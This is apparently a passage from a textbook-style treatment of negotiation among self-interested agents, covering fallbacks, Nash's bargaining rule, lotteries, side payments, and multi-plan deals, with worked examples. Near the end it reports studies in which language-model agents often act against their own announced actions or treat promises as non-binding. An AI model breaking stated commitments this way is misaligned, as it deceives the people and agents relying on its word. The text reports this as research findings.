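In the second row, agent 1 is protected because it doesn't value its goal enough to pursue it alone. If the goal is worth 1.5, agent 1 will stay at home rather than incur a cost of 2, but it will accept a lottery with an expected cost of 1. Agent 2 therefore can't count on agent 1's help without offering something in return.

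In the third row, agent 1 has another plan with the same cost that doesn't help agent 2, so it can refuse agent 2 a free ride without losing anything.

In the last row, agent 1 could threaten to cover the black block again unless agent 2 takes part in the lottery, but carrying out the threat would cost it 2 and bring it nothing. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting such threats, because an opponent can dismiss a threat as bombast unless the player making it would want to carry it out. Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents keep their public commitments, so agent 1 could make the threat credible by publicly committing to it. But agent 2 could announce first that it will never lift a block, so the outcome would depend on who spoke first.

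Agent 1 can try waiting too. In the blocks world waiting carries no penalty, so neither agent has a natural reason to give in. Agent 2 may eventually move the white block, but it can put that block on the table as easily as on the grey one, so agent 1 can't be sure that waiting will help.

In other cases, an agent loses something by waiting. On the weekend when the wife drives to her baseball game, her husband gets an empty garage without moving the car if he is content to start his carpentry when she leaves. If he wants to start at nine and the game is at two, he may prefer to move the car himself. She has little to gain by waiting for him to move it, because she would miss the start of the game.

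### A zero point or a floor

An agent that knows what it would get by refusing the joint plan (its fallback) still has to decide how to use that figure. It can measure its gains from the fallback, making the fallback the zero point for dividing the benefit. Or it can treat the fallback only as a minimum, which rules out any deal that gives it less but doesn't otherwise affect the division.

Binmore and colleagues compare offers over time in a simple case. Players A and B take turns proposing how to divide a dollar, and both lose a little from each delay. A player who has just refused an offer may leave and take an outside option instead. If the delays are short, the two split the dollar almost equally, and an outside option changes the split only if it is worth more than a player would get by staying. In the table, A has no outside option and the amounts are rounded to whole cents:

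| B's outside option | Split if the option is the zero point | Split if the option is a floor |
|---|---|---|
| None | A 50, B 50 | A 50, B 50 |
| 30 cents | A 35, B 65 | A 50, B 50 |
| 60 cents | A 20, B 80 | A 40, B 60 |

When B's outside option is the zero point, B first receives its value and the players share the rest equally. The last column gives the figures from the strategic model. If B is offered 50 cents and could get 30 elsewhere, B would lose by leaving, so A can ignore the threat to leave. If B could get 60 cents elsewhere, A has to match that but has no reason to offer more.

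The result depends on when a player can leave. In this model a player must hear an offer before leaving, so the other side always has a last chance to persuade it to stay. Binmore and colleagues report that the economist Avner Shaked, thinking of telephone deals, changed the rule so that a player can leave after its own offer is refused. Several outcomes then become possible, because the other side may or may not believe that an offer is final. Programs that negotiate by exchanging messages could fit either model, depending on their protocol.

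In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the floor against the common practice of using outside options as the zero point, and found that the floor predicted the outcomes well by comparison. Using the fallback as a zero point isn't always a mistake, though. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) analyse two reasons for bargainers to settle, impatience and the risk that talks break down. In both cases the outcome approaches Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, provided the analyst has chosen the proper disagreement point.

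When two agents have stand-alone costs of 4 and 2, we can measure each agent's gain from its worth, while requiring that neither bears a higher cost than it would by refusing the deal. Equal worths of 10 suggest an expected cost of 3 each, which an even lottery over the roles would give. But agent 2 can act alone at a cost of 2, so the deal has to change to a cost of 4 for agent 1 and 2 for agent 2. If agent 2's stand-alone cost were 3.5 and nothing else changed, it would gain nothing by leaving, and the even lottery would still be acceptable.

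## Assigning the roles

Two agents who know that an acceptable joint plan exists still have to choose one and decide who does which part. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give a small example in which the plan with the lowest total cost isn't the most even one. Its roles cost 6 and 3, for a total of 9, so one agent does twice as much as the other. The other plan has two roles that cost 5 each, for a total of 10.

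### Drawing lots

Zlotkin and Rosenschein let the agents draw lots for the roles in the plan with the lower total cost. With even odds, each agent expects a cost of 4.5, so before the draw both prefer the lottery to the even plan, in which each has a cost of 5. After the draw, the agent whose role costs 6 is worse off than under the even plan, but it still carries out its role because promises are binding in the model.

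The agents need one random draw that both can see. Amar (2026), in *Formalizing Cooperation and Competition*, gives an example with two travellers and two routes. If both take route 1, each has a cost of 8, and if both take route 2, each has a cost of 7. If they split up, the one on route 1 has a cost of 4 and the one on route 2 has a cost of 5. If one coin toss decides who takes which route, each has an expected cost of 4.5. If each traveller tossed a separate coin, they would end up on the same route half the time, and each would have an expected cost of 6. Programs that can't observe the same coin can use cryptographic protocols to simulate a shared toss.

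### The product-maximising rule

Even odds are the obvious choice when the agents are in the same position. Otherwise, they need a rule for setting the odds. Zlotkin and Rosenschein use Nash's bargaining solution, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two agents' gains. They expect the agents' designers to agree on this rule in advance and build it into the negotiation.

Suppose each agent's goal is worth 7 to it. With fixed roles of 6 and 3, the gains are 1 and 4, and their product is 4. With roles of 5 and 5, the gains are 2 and 2, and the product is again 4. The lottery over the roles of 6 and 3 gives each agent an expected gain of 2.5. The product is then 6.25, so the lottery satisfies the rule.

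Nash derived the rule from five requirements for a fair deal:

- **Individual rationality:** neither agent gets less than it would without an agreement.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other deal is better for one agent without being worse for the other.
- **Symmetry:** if the agents are in interchangeable positions, they gain equally.
- **Invariance:** the deal doesn't change if one agent measures its gains in cents instead of dollars or starts counting from a different zero.
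- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** if some deals that the agents wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, the chosen deal stays the same.

Nash proved that only the product-maximising deal meets all five. The proof assumes a continuous range of possible deals, which joint plans don't always provide. Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore treat the rule as a reasonable choice where it applies. If several deals tie for the highest product, they take the one with the largest total gain, and if a tie remains, they pick at random.

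In the shared-base example, the role costs are 2 and 6 and the worths are 3 and 6. The worths add up to 9 and the plan costs 8, so the agents have a gain of 1 to share. Whatever the odds, their expected gains add up to 1, and two numbers with a fixed sum have the largest product when they are equal. Each agent should therefore gain 1/2. Agent 1 gets this by taking the cheap role with probability 7/8:

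- Agent 1 expects a cost of 7/8 × 2 + 1/8 × 6 = 2.5 and gains 3 − 2.5 = 1/2.
- Agent 2 expects a cost of 1/8 × 2 + 7/8 × 6 = 5.5 and gains 6 − 5.5 = 1/2.

The agents face the same task and differ only in how much they are willing to pay. The one willing to pay more expects to pay more than twice as much as the other.

A lottery can't always equalise the gains. If both roles cost 4 and the outcome is worth 10 to one agent and 5 to the other, their gains are 6 and 1 whichever role each takes.

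### When a lottery wastes effort

A lottery that swaps the roles within one plan leaves the total cost unchanged. The couple can't swap roles, so they have to draw lots between two different plans, one of which takes 10 minutes longer in total.

Suppose getting to work is worth 30 minutes of travel to him and 25 to her, and the alternative is that both stay at home. If he drives, he gains 30 − 27 = 3 and she gains 25 − 15 = 10. If she drives, he gains 30 − 20 = 10 and she loses 32 − 25 = 7. Let p be the probability that he drives. His expected gain is then 10 − 7p and hers is 17p − 7, so the product is

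(10 − 7p)(17p − 7) = −119p² + 219p − 70.

The product of the two gains is largest at p = 219/238, or about 0.92. The rule lowers p below 1 because the product rises whenever one agent's gain grows by a larger percentage than the other's shrinks. Lowering p from 1 by one percentage point adds 0.07 minutes to his gain of 3 minutes, or 2.3%, and takes 0.17 minutes from her gain of 10 minutes, or 1.7%. The two percentages are equal when p is about 0.92.

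| Arrangement | His gain | Her gain | Total gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He always drives | 3 | 10 | 13 | 30 |
| Lottery with p = 219/238 | 3.56 | 8.64 | 12.20 | 30.76 |
| Lottery with equal gains (p = 17/24) | 5.04 | 5.04 | 10.08 | 25.42 |
| He always drives, and she pays him 3.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 13 | 42.25 |

Compared with driving every time, the product-maximising lottery gains him about half a minute and loses her about 1.4 minutes. The difference is the expected time lost to an 8% chance that they use the slower plan. A lottery that made their gains equal would waste almost 3 minutes on average.

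Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, objects to lotteries on other grounds. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Nash's rule requires the arbitrator to toss a coin and to prefer the toss to giving the item directly to either person. An expected-utility maximiser can't have that preference, because the toss is worth the average of the two outcomes, and an average can't exceed both. Peitler accepts that people may value a public toss for its own sake, and that a toss can break a tie or stop a biased arbitrator from favouring someone, but none of these reasons makes the lottery itself a better allocation.

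Peitler's alternative, the relative utilitarian rule, scales each agent's gain so that no agreement counts as 0 and the agent's best acceptable deal counts as 1, then picks the deal with the largest sum of scaled gains. The husband's best deal is the lottery that leaves his wife with no gain, which gives him about 7.1 minutes. Her best deal gives her 10. Moving one percentage point of probability from his driving to hers adds about 1% of his best gain and takes away 1.7% of hers, so under this rule he always drives. For the roles of 6 and 3 with equal worths, the rule picks the lower-cost plan and accepts either assignment or any lottery over the two.

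The objection matters most when one program decides for both agents and should have consistent preferences of its own. When two agents negotiate for themselves, they have no shared preferences to keep consistent, and each may accept a lottery because the lottery is better than what that agent would otherwise get.

### Taking turns

If the same two agents meet every day, they can replace the lottery with a schedule. By alternating between the roles that cost 6 and 3, each agent has an average cost of 4.5, as with the lottery, but without depending on luck.

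Taking turns can also waste effort, because each morning the wife drives still takes 10 minutes longer in total. Turns also come in whole mornings. If the couple plan five mornings at a time, the product is 30 when he drives on all five and 29.04 when she drives on one. Over ten mornings, the product is larger when she drives once, at 30.71, than when he drives every morning.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model rules out taking turns because it treats each negotiation separately. Without enforcement, taking turns also requires the agents to care enough about the future. Suppose each goal is worth 5, so the role that costs 6 brings a loss of 1 and the role that costs 3 brings a gain of 2. Suppose also that if an agent refuses the costlier role, the other never deals with it again. Let γ, between 0 and 1, be the weight an agent gives to the next encounter relative to the present one. The agent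 will take the costlier role today only if −1 + 2γ is at least 0, so γ has to be at least 1/2. If each goal is worth 4.6, the loss is 1.4 and the gain is 1.6, so γ has to be at least 0.875. Taking turns therefore requires more patience when there is less to gain from cooperating.

This follows the logic of the *folk theorem* in game theory. If players meet repeatedly and are patient enough, they can threaten to stop cooperating and so sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could guarantee itself.

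The agents must also agree on who starts with the lower-cost role, which they can settle with a single coin toss. With worths of 5 and γ = 0.9, the agent that starts with it can expect a total gain of about 5.8, compared with 4.2 for the other.

Agreeing on who starts matters even more when neither agent can reach its goal unless they do different things. In the game Snowdrift, two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would rather the other shovelled, but would shovel rather than stay stuck. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reports on pairs of language-model agents that played this game for ten rounds. Both agents switched actions every round in 583 of 600 pairs using the model Qwen and in 526 of 599 pairs using Granite. In 88% of those Qwen pairs and 80% of those Granite pairs, the agents switched in step, so both shovelled in one round and both waited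 in the next instead of taking turns.

### Side payments

If the wife pays her husband the equivalent of 3.5 minutes each time he drives, each gains 6.5 minutes. They always use the better plan, and the payment divides the gain fairly. Without payments, they can divide the gain only through their choice of plan, so they sometimes choose a worse one. Instead of paying him money, she could take over a chore that would have taken him 3.5 minutes, as long as it takes her no longer.

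Payments also make the min condition unnecessary. Without them, an agent's cost can't fall below the cost of the cheaper role, so that role must cost no more than the smaller of the two limits. With payments, an agent's net cost is its role cost minus what it receives, so it can be any number, even negative. Payments between the agents cancel out, so their net costs still add up to r1 + r2. If that total is within the sum of their limits, they can divide it so that neither exceeds its own limit.

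This solves the earlier example that failed only the min condition, where the stand-alone costs are 10 and 1 and the two roles cost 4 each. If agent 1 pays 4.5 to agent 2, agent 1's net cost is 8.5, and agent 2 ends up 0.5 ahead instead of incurring a cost of 1. Each agent is better off by 1.5 than alone. They also no longer need to fall back on the plan whose roles cost 1 and 9, for a total of 10 instead of 8.

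Agents with fixed roles can also use payments to make up for losses. If the wife counts a passenger minute as half a driving minute, the lift leaves him 7 minutes worse off than travelling alone and her 7.5 minutes better off, so any payment from her to him worth between 7 and 7.5 minutes leaves neither worse off.

But payments between the agents can't fix a plan that fails the sum condition. Amar proves this for travellers on congested routes. In Amar's example, each traveller alone would have a cost of 4, and the two together have a cost of at least 9. No division of 9 gives each of them 4 or less, so they would need an outside subsidy of at least 1, which equals the coordination overhead. If the couple count all minutes equally and insist on being no worse off than alone, someone else would have to contribute the equivalent of 7 minutes.

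Engineers use payments of this kind too. Fele, Debada and colleagues (2018), in *Coalitional control for self-organizing agents*, let the controllers of a simulated power grid join forces, and they redistribute the benefit to make up for any increase in a member's own costs. (Designers can also use payments to give agents a reason to report their costs truthfully, which is a separate problem.)

### When promises to pay backfire

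So far, the agents have been able to commit to both their roles and their payments. If they can commit only to payments, a promise to pay can become a weapon. Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, illustrate this with two drivers heading towards each other:

| What they do | Driver 1 gets | Driver 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both swerve | 0 | 0 |
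| Driver 1 swerves, driver 2 goes straight | 1 | 2 |
| Driver 1 goes straight, driver 2 swerves | 2 | 0 |
| Both go straight | −10 | −10 |

The total payoff is highest, at 3, when only driver 1 swerves. But driver 1 can publicly commit to giving driver 2 a payment of 20 in that case. Swerving while driver 2 goes straight would then leave driver 1 with −19, which is worse than a crash. Driver 1 will therefore go straight whatever driver 2 does, so driver 2 has to swerve to avoid a crash. Driver 1 gets 2 instead of 1 and never has to pay, but the total falls from 3 to 2.

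Geffner and colleagues prevent this by letting players add only a small amount to their pledges in each round, and pledging continues only if everyone agrees. In one of their examples, two players get nothing if both choose A, and 10 and −3 if both choose B. If they choose differently, each loses 2. Player 1 pledges 1 unit per round for the case in which both choose B. After six rounds, choosing B together is worth 4 to player 1 and 3 to player 2, so both prefer it to A. If either player does anything unexpected, they stop pledging and both choose A. The limit works because no single round of pledges is large enough to make A unusable as a fallback.

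Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate games, this procedure can reach any division of the best total that both players strictly prefer to a stable outcome of the original game. They suggest a default such as equal shares, since the players may still disagree about which division to aim for. *Stabilizing Welfare-Maximizing Decisions via Endogenous Transfers* (Kavner, 2026) gives a related result for group decisions that require consensus. Voluntary payment contracts can always support the choice with the largest total benefit, so that no group of agents gains by breaking away.

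### Bargaining over plans and payments together

Agents can also settle the plan and the payment in one negotiation. In *Bargain over Joint Plans* (2010), by Huang, Zhang and colleagues, they take turns offering a joint plan with a side payment. The agreement they reach has the largest total gain of any plan and comes as close as possible to the *ideal point*, where each agent gets what it would from its favourite plan.

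*A Mechanism of Generating Joint Plans for Self-interested Agents* (Huang, 2012) describes a closely related procedure in which an arbitrator collects proposals, but the agents never reveal how much they value a plan. Each agent first lists the plans that are better for it than having no agreement, and the arbitrator keeps those that are on every list. Each agent then proposes the remaining plans one at a time, from best to worst. If the next plan is worth 3 units less to the agent than the current one, the agent waits 3 rounds before proposing it. The arbitrator counts these rounds as concessions and looks for the plan that requires the fewest in total.

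In Huang's example, three agents have eight possible plans. Their best possible gains are 12, 3 and 6, and the table shows the two plans that all three have proposed by the eighth round:

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Total gain | Total concessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 12 | 3 | 6 | 21 | 0 |
| Plan 3 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 14 | 7 |
| Plan 4 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 16 | 5 |
| Plan 4 after payment | 11 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 5 |

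Plan 4 requires fewer concessions, so the arbitrator chooses it. Agent 1 concedes nothing, agent 2 concedes 2 units and agent 3 concedes 3. Agent 1 therefore pays agent 3 one unit, which makes the concessions 1, 2 and 2. Payments have to be in whole units, so the three can't split the 5 units equally, and a random draw decides which of them concedes only 1.

The procedure misses some deals because it rules out plans before it considers payments. If the agents in Huang's model can't agree, one of them, picked at random, acts alone while the others do nothing. Each spouse then has an even chance of having the car alone, which is worth 10, so each expects to gain 5 without an agreement. He gains only 3 from driving her, so that plan isn't on his list, and the negotiation fails. Yet if she paid him 3.5, both would gain 6.5.

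### Roles that agents have reason to keep

The product-maximising lottery works only if its result can be enforced. If the wife draws the role of driver, she has to spend 32 minutes in the car for a goal that is worth 25 to her, so she would rather stay at home. Payments have a similar weakness. If she pays in advance, her husband can take the money and drive off alone, and if she agrees to pay on arrival, she can get out without paying.

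One solution is to consider only joint plans that neither agent would gain by leaving. In Shedlezki and Agmon's route problem, the agents can list the candidates quickly, because for each point where their cooperation might end, at most one stable pair of routes is worth considering. Several pairs may remain, and one may favour agent 1 and another agent 2. Shedlezki and Agmon use bargaining rules to choose among them. If the agents draw lots between two stable pairs, the result needs no enforcement, because neither agent would gain by leaving either pair. But considering only stable pairs sometimes means giving up a quicker shared route.

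Murray and Gordon (2006), in *Multi-Robot Negotiation*, find stable plans in a more general setting, where agents repeatedly observe the situation, talk and then act at the same time. Talk is not binding, so a plan is stable only if, at every step, every agent expects to do at least as well by following it as by cheating once and being punished for the rest of the encounter. The condition −1 + 2γ ≥ 0 for taking turns is a simple case of this requirement. The punishment must also be one that the other agents would carry out.

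The agents negotiate in two phases. They first take turns revealing stable plans, which the others check. Then they take turns proposing one of these plans or a lottery over several. After each round, the talks may end, with a small probability, and leave everyone with a poor default plan, so each agent has an incentive to make reasonable offers. Murray and Gordon show that rational agents will agree on a deal close to the product-maximising one.

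In one experiment, two players steered a robot together. Each controlled the speed of one wheel and wanted the robot to visit its own list of landmarks. Either player could punish the other by stopping its own wheel. The program approximated the set of achievable payoffs by storing a few points for each of about 25,000 states. With 2 points per state, the players tossed a coin to choose between two routes, each of which suited one of them. With 4 or more, they found a route that served both.

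The test for cheating probably ruled out few plans here, because the players were patient (γ = 0.99) and either could stop the robot altogether. Finding a stable plan mostly took computation, which ran for a few hours with 32 points per state. Agents that settle on a coin toss between two selfish plans may therefore not have searched long enough for a better one. Computing power also affected how the players shared the gains. A player with more of it than the other could get a better deal by revealing only the plans that suited it.

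Jordán and Onaindia coordinate agents without punishments, using two games, one inside the other. Each agent has a short list of its own plans. The inner game schedules one plan from each agent. At each time step, an agent either performs its next action or waits, choosing by looking ahead to what the others will do. The method then compares the resulting payoffs for every combination of plans in the outer game, in search of a Nash equilibrium. An agent's payoff is 10 for each goal it reaches, minus the length of its plan and a penalty for delay.

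In the first problem, the agents' stable joint plan also had the highest total payoff of any combination. Both agents carried out their best plans with a delay of two steps, and they received 15 and 16. Alone, they would have received 17 and 18.

In the second problem, agents A and B could each reach both goals with a short plan or a long one, but they couldn't both use the short plan. When each step of delay cost 1, there were two equilibria without randomisation, with payoffs of 15 and 14 or 14 and 15, depending on who got the short plan. When each step cost 3.5, Jordán and Onaindia report a single equilibrium in which both use the long plan and get 9 each. These are the payoffs when A uses its long plan:

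| B's plan | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Short plan for both goals | 9 | 7.5 |
| Long plan for both goals | 9 | 9 |
| Plan for goal 1 only | 16 | −1.5 |
| Plan for goal 2 only | 16 | 9 |

B gets 9 whether it uses its long plan or settles for goal 2, so it has no reason to switch from one to the other. A's long plan is its best reply to both. The combination with payoffs of 16 and 9 is therefore also an equilibrium, although Jordán and Onaindia list only the one with 9 and 9. The loss of 7 comes from choosing the worse equilibrium, not from requiring an equilibrium. If A could transfer even a small part of its payoff to B for settling for goal 2, B would prefer that goal, and both would get more than 9.

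## When no joint plan satisfies both agents

All the ways of assigning roles start from a joint plan that both agents would accept. Zlotkin and Rosenschein give three reasons why an encounter may have no such plan. The reason matters, because it determines what could remove the conflict:

| Cause | Example | What could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| The goals contradict each other | One agent wants the white block on the black one, and the other wants the black block on the white one | A change in one agent's goal |
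| No sequence of actions leads to a state that meets both goals | The couple want to reach two workplaces in a car with one seat | Other means, such as a second car |
| Reaching such a state costs more than the agents will pay | Each agent needs the other's block as a base, the plan costs 8, and the goals are worth 3 and 4 | A cheaper plan, or agents that value their goals more |

As Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1990) argued in *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains*, agents in conflict can still cooperate up to a point.

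### Tossing a coin for the goal

The simplest deal is a coin toss to decide whose goal the agents meet. The winner carries out its stand-alone plan and the loser does nothing. If q is an agent's chance of winning, w the worth of its goal and c the cost of its stand-alone plan, the agent's expected gain is q(w − c).

The product-maximising rule always makes the coin fair. If agent 1 wins with probability q, the product of the two gains is q(1 − q)(w1 − c1)(w2 − c2). The worths and costs only scale this product, so they don't affect the best q, which is 1/2 because q(1 − q) is largest there.

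Suppose getting to work is worth 22 minutes of travel to the husband and 20 to the wife. Neither lift is acceptable to both, and neither is any lottery over the two. A taxi, at 30 minutes, is more than the trip is worth to either of them. They can still toss a coin for the car, and the loser stays at home.

| Deal | His gain | Her gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair toss for the car | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
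| She always takes the car | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| She always takes the car and pays him 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |

The fair toss is inefficient because half the time the car goes to him, although he gains less from it. Their combined gain is largest if she always drives, but then he gets nothing. She could pay him enough that he does better than with the toss and she does no worse. Zlotkin and Rosenschein point this out but keep to their assumption that agents can't pay each other. They also leave aside promises of later favours. One problem with these is that an agent with no limit on its debts could keep settling old ones with new ones.

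The one exception to the fair coin toss is when one agent's goal is already met. Suppose the car is in the garage, the wife wants it to stay there, and the husband wants the space for his carpentry. The formula still gives a fair toss, because it calculates her gain as if her goal were unmet. But she will refuse any toss, because the car stays where it is if the talks fail.

### Sharing work before the toss

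Agents whose goals conflict may still have some work in common. In one of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, one agent wants to move a block from slot 2 to slot 1, and the other wants to move it to slot 3. Both also want to reverse a stack of two blocks in slot 4. For an agent working alone, reversing the stack costs 8 and moving the single block costs 2, so each agent's stand-alone cost is 10. Each goal is worth 12.

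If they toss at once, the winner gains 2 and the loser gains nothing, so each expects to gain 1. It's better to reverse the stack together first, at a cost of 2 each, and then toss for the single block. The winner pays another 2 to move it. This is a *semi-cooperative deal*, and an agent's expected gain from it is

q(w − d) − k,

where k is the agent's expected cost in the shared work and d is what it would cost the agent to finish alone if it won. Here the gain is 1/2 × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3.

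The paper gives the gain in this example as 4, calculated as 1/2 × (12 − 2 − 2), but this leaves out the loser's effort. The winner gains 8 and the loser loses 2, so the average is 3. The paper's own definition also gives 3, and its later figures for the same encounter follow that definition, with a gain of 1 when each goal is worth 8 and 2 when each is worth 10.

If each goal is worth 8, neither agent would pursue its own alone at a cost of 10, yet the two have an acceptable deal. Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that a semi-cooperative deal always exists if each goal is worth at least its stand-alone cost, since the agents can toss a coin immediately. In this example, a deal exists even though that condition fails.

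Once the agents have shared some work, the coin they toss is not always fair. Suppose the goals are worth 12 to agent 1 and 8 to agent 2. With a fair toss after the shared work, the agents gain 3 and 1, for a product of 3. If agent 1 instead wins with probability 13/30, or about 43%, they gain 2.33 and 1.4, and the product rises to about 3.27. The rule shifts the odds in agent 2's favour because a fair toss would leave agent 2 with little in return for its share of the work.

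### Gambling when both goals are possible

Agents can also prefer a coin toss even when they could meet both goals. Zlotkin and Rosenschein show this with a table of 17 slots that holds five copies of the shared-base problem and two stacks that both agents want reversed. Each agent's goal covers its own five blocks and both stacks, so its stand-alone cost is 5 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 26, which is also what the goal is worth.

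To meet both goals, the agents reverse the two stacks together, at a cost of 4 each, and carry out five plans. Each plan has one role that costs 6 and one that costs 2, so the five plans cost each agent 20 on average. Each agent's average total cost is therefore 24 and its gain is 2, so each welcomes the other's presence.

Alternatively, they can reverse the two stacks together and then toss a coin. The winner moves its own five blocks, which takes 10, and gains 26 − 4 − 10 = 12. The loser loses the 4 it put into reversing the stacks. On average each gains 4, twice as much as if they met both goals.

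The gamble cuts an agent's expected cost from 24 to 9, which saves 15, and halves its chance of reaching its goal, which loses half the goal's worth. It is therefore the better deal as long as the worth is below 30:

| Worth of each goal | Gain from meeting both goals | Gain from the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | −4 | 1 |
| 24 | 0 | 3 |
| 26 | 2 | 4 |
| 30 | 6 | 6 |
| 34 | 10 | 8 |

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a borderline situation because it arises only when a goal is worth little more than it costs. They also prove that a semi-cooperative deal can be better than the plans that meet both goals only if the deal itself never meets both. If agent 1's winning the toss would satisfy agent 2 as well, agent 2 would rather lose, because it would reach its goal without doing the remaining work. The agents might as well drop the toss and let agent 1 finish, which is an ordinary joint plan.

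The preference for the gamble depends on two assumptions of the model. First, agents care only about expected gains. An even chance of 12 or −4 averages 4, which is more than a sure 2, but a cautious owner might prefer the 2. Second, goals are all or nothing, so the loser gets no credit for the two reversed stacks it wanted. *Compromise in negotiation* drops the second assumption and gives each state a worth, so an agent can partly reach its goal. If each reversed stack were worth 8 by itself and each of the five blocks 2, the agents could reverse the stacks and stop, and each would gain 16 − 4 = 12 without a toss.

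### Tossing first and working for the winner

In a semi-cooperative deal, cooperation ends with the toss. In a *multi-plan deal*, the agents agree on two joint plans, one for each goal, and toss to decide which to carry out together. If an agent's role costs a when it wins and b when it loses, its expected gain is

q(w − a) − (1 − q)b.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein illustrate this with two stacks of two blocks, in slots 2 and 3. Agent 1 wants the stack in slot 3 reversed and the one in slot 2 left as it is. Agent 2 wants the stack in slot 2 reversed and the one in slot 3 left as it is. The goals contradict each other, and the agents have no useful work to share before they know who has won. Reversing either stack costs 8 for one agent working alone, or 2 each for two working together. Each goal is worth 10.

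| Arrangement | Winner's gain | Loser's gain | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss, and the winner works alone | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| No other agent present | – | – | 2 |
| Toss, and both work for the winner | 8 | −2 | 3 |

Although the two goals have nothing in common, each agent can do better than it would alone, because reversing a stack together halves the total work. By cooperating, each agent gives up certain success at 8 units of work for an even chance of success at 2 units. This leaves the agent better off only if its goal is worth less than 12 units of work.

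A multi-plan deal may also work when agents can't take each other's roles. The agents can divide the gain by adjusting the odds of the toss, so they don't need a second lottery over who does what.

### The order of deal types

*Cooperation and conflict resolution via negotiation* (1991) presents a "deal hierarchy", a partial order among kinds of deal. In the 1996 version, it has four levels, and each level includes the one before:

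1. A joint plan with fixed roles.
2. A lottery over the roles of a joint plan. Fixed roles are the case in which one outcome is certain.
3. A semi-cooperative deal. A lottery over roles is the case in which the shared work already meets both goals, so the toss changes nothing.
4. A multi-plan deal. A semi-cooperative deal is the case in which both plans begin with the same shared work and the winner then finishes alone.

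Zlotkin and Rosenschein conclude that agents do at least as well by negotiating over a wider class of deals, because it contains every deal in the narrower one. This is true of the product of their gains, but one agent can still lose. Suppose getting to work is worth 28 to the husband and 25 to the wife. If they bargain only over lifts, the product-maximising lottery has him drive about 78% of the time and gives him 2.6 and her 6.2, for a product of 15.9. If they can also toss for the car, the fair toss gives him 4 and her 5, for a product of 20, so the wife would prefer to exclude the toss.

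### Why the loser would keep its promise

Once an agent has lost the toss in a multi-plan deal, it has to work for a goal it doesn't want. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that promises are binding. Without that assumption, the example with two stacks turns into a Prisoner's Dilemma, the game in which each player does better by defecting but both do worse if both defect. The table gives the expected gains, with agent 1's first:

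| | Agent 2 helps if it loses | Agent 2 doesn't help if it loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 helps if it loses** | 3 and 3 | 0 and 4 |
| **Agent 1 doesn't help if it loses** | 4 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

Whatever agent 2 does, agent 1 gains 1 more by not helping.

The agents can reduce the problem by tossing the coin as late as possible. In the example with the stack in slot 4, both want the stack reversed, so each has a reason to do its share while it could still win. After the toss, the loser only has to stay out of the way, but even that requires a promise, because for 2 units of effort the loser could move the single block to its own slot and achieve a goal worth 12.

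Language models don't reliably keep such promises. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in six one-shot games. Each model saw every player's announcement, including its own, and then chose its action in private. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. This figure may overstate how often a model would break a deal it had negotiated, because the researchers assigned the announcements and set no penalty for breaking them.

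Trouble also arises when only one agent takes promises seriously. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models state a private plan, announce an action and then act, over ten rounds. Some models treated announcements as binding and others as non-binding. The resulting payoff gaps appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. In the table above, the corresponding outcome is 0 for the agent that helps and 4 for the one that doesn't.

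Repeated encounters can give the loser a reason to help. Suppose an agent that refuses once never gets help from the other again. Refusing saves it 2 now but lowers its expected gain in every later encounter from 3 to 1. With γ as the weight on the next encounter, as for agents that take turns, helping is at least as good as refusing when 2γ/(1 − γ) ≥ 2, or γ ≥ 1/2. *CoopEval* (2026), which tests ways of sustaining cooperation among language-model agents, adds that the players must not know when the repetition will end. If they did, the loser of the last toss would have no reason to help, and the same would then hold for each earlier toss.

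*CoopEval* also covers mediators, to which agents can delegate their decisions. A mediator for the two stacks could toss the coin and direct both agents if both delegated to it. If only one did, the mediator could direct that agent to work for its own goal if the agent won the toss and to do nothing if it lost. Delegating would then never leave an agent worse off than refusing to help, because the agent would gain 3 if the other delegated too and at least 1 if not.

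Another solution is a contract that an outside authority can enforce. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) describes a contract as a record that all the agents can see and sign, so that the authority knows what they agreed to. For a multi-plan deal, the record would need to include the odds, the result of the toss and each agent's work under either result.

These remedies all assume that the agents reach a deal. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) had language-model agents staff two tasks in a simulated company. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had each confided to colleagues that they wouldn't work with a third, Bob, because he had harassed them. One of the two had to work with him, so their agents' goals contradicted each other. Most runs ended with the tasks unstaffed because neither agent gave way.

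A fair coin toss could have settled who worked with Bob, but the theory doesn't imply that both agents should accept one. A fair toss is acceptable to an agent only if it gains at least as much by winning as it loses by losing, compared with having no deal. An agent that would rather leave the tasks unstaffed than put its user next to a harasser may expect a loss from any fair toss.

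## When agents misstate their goals or their limits

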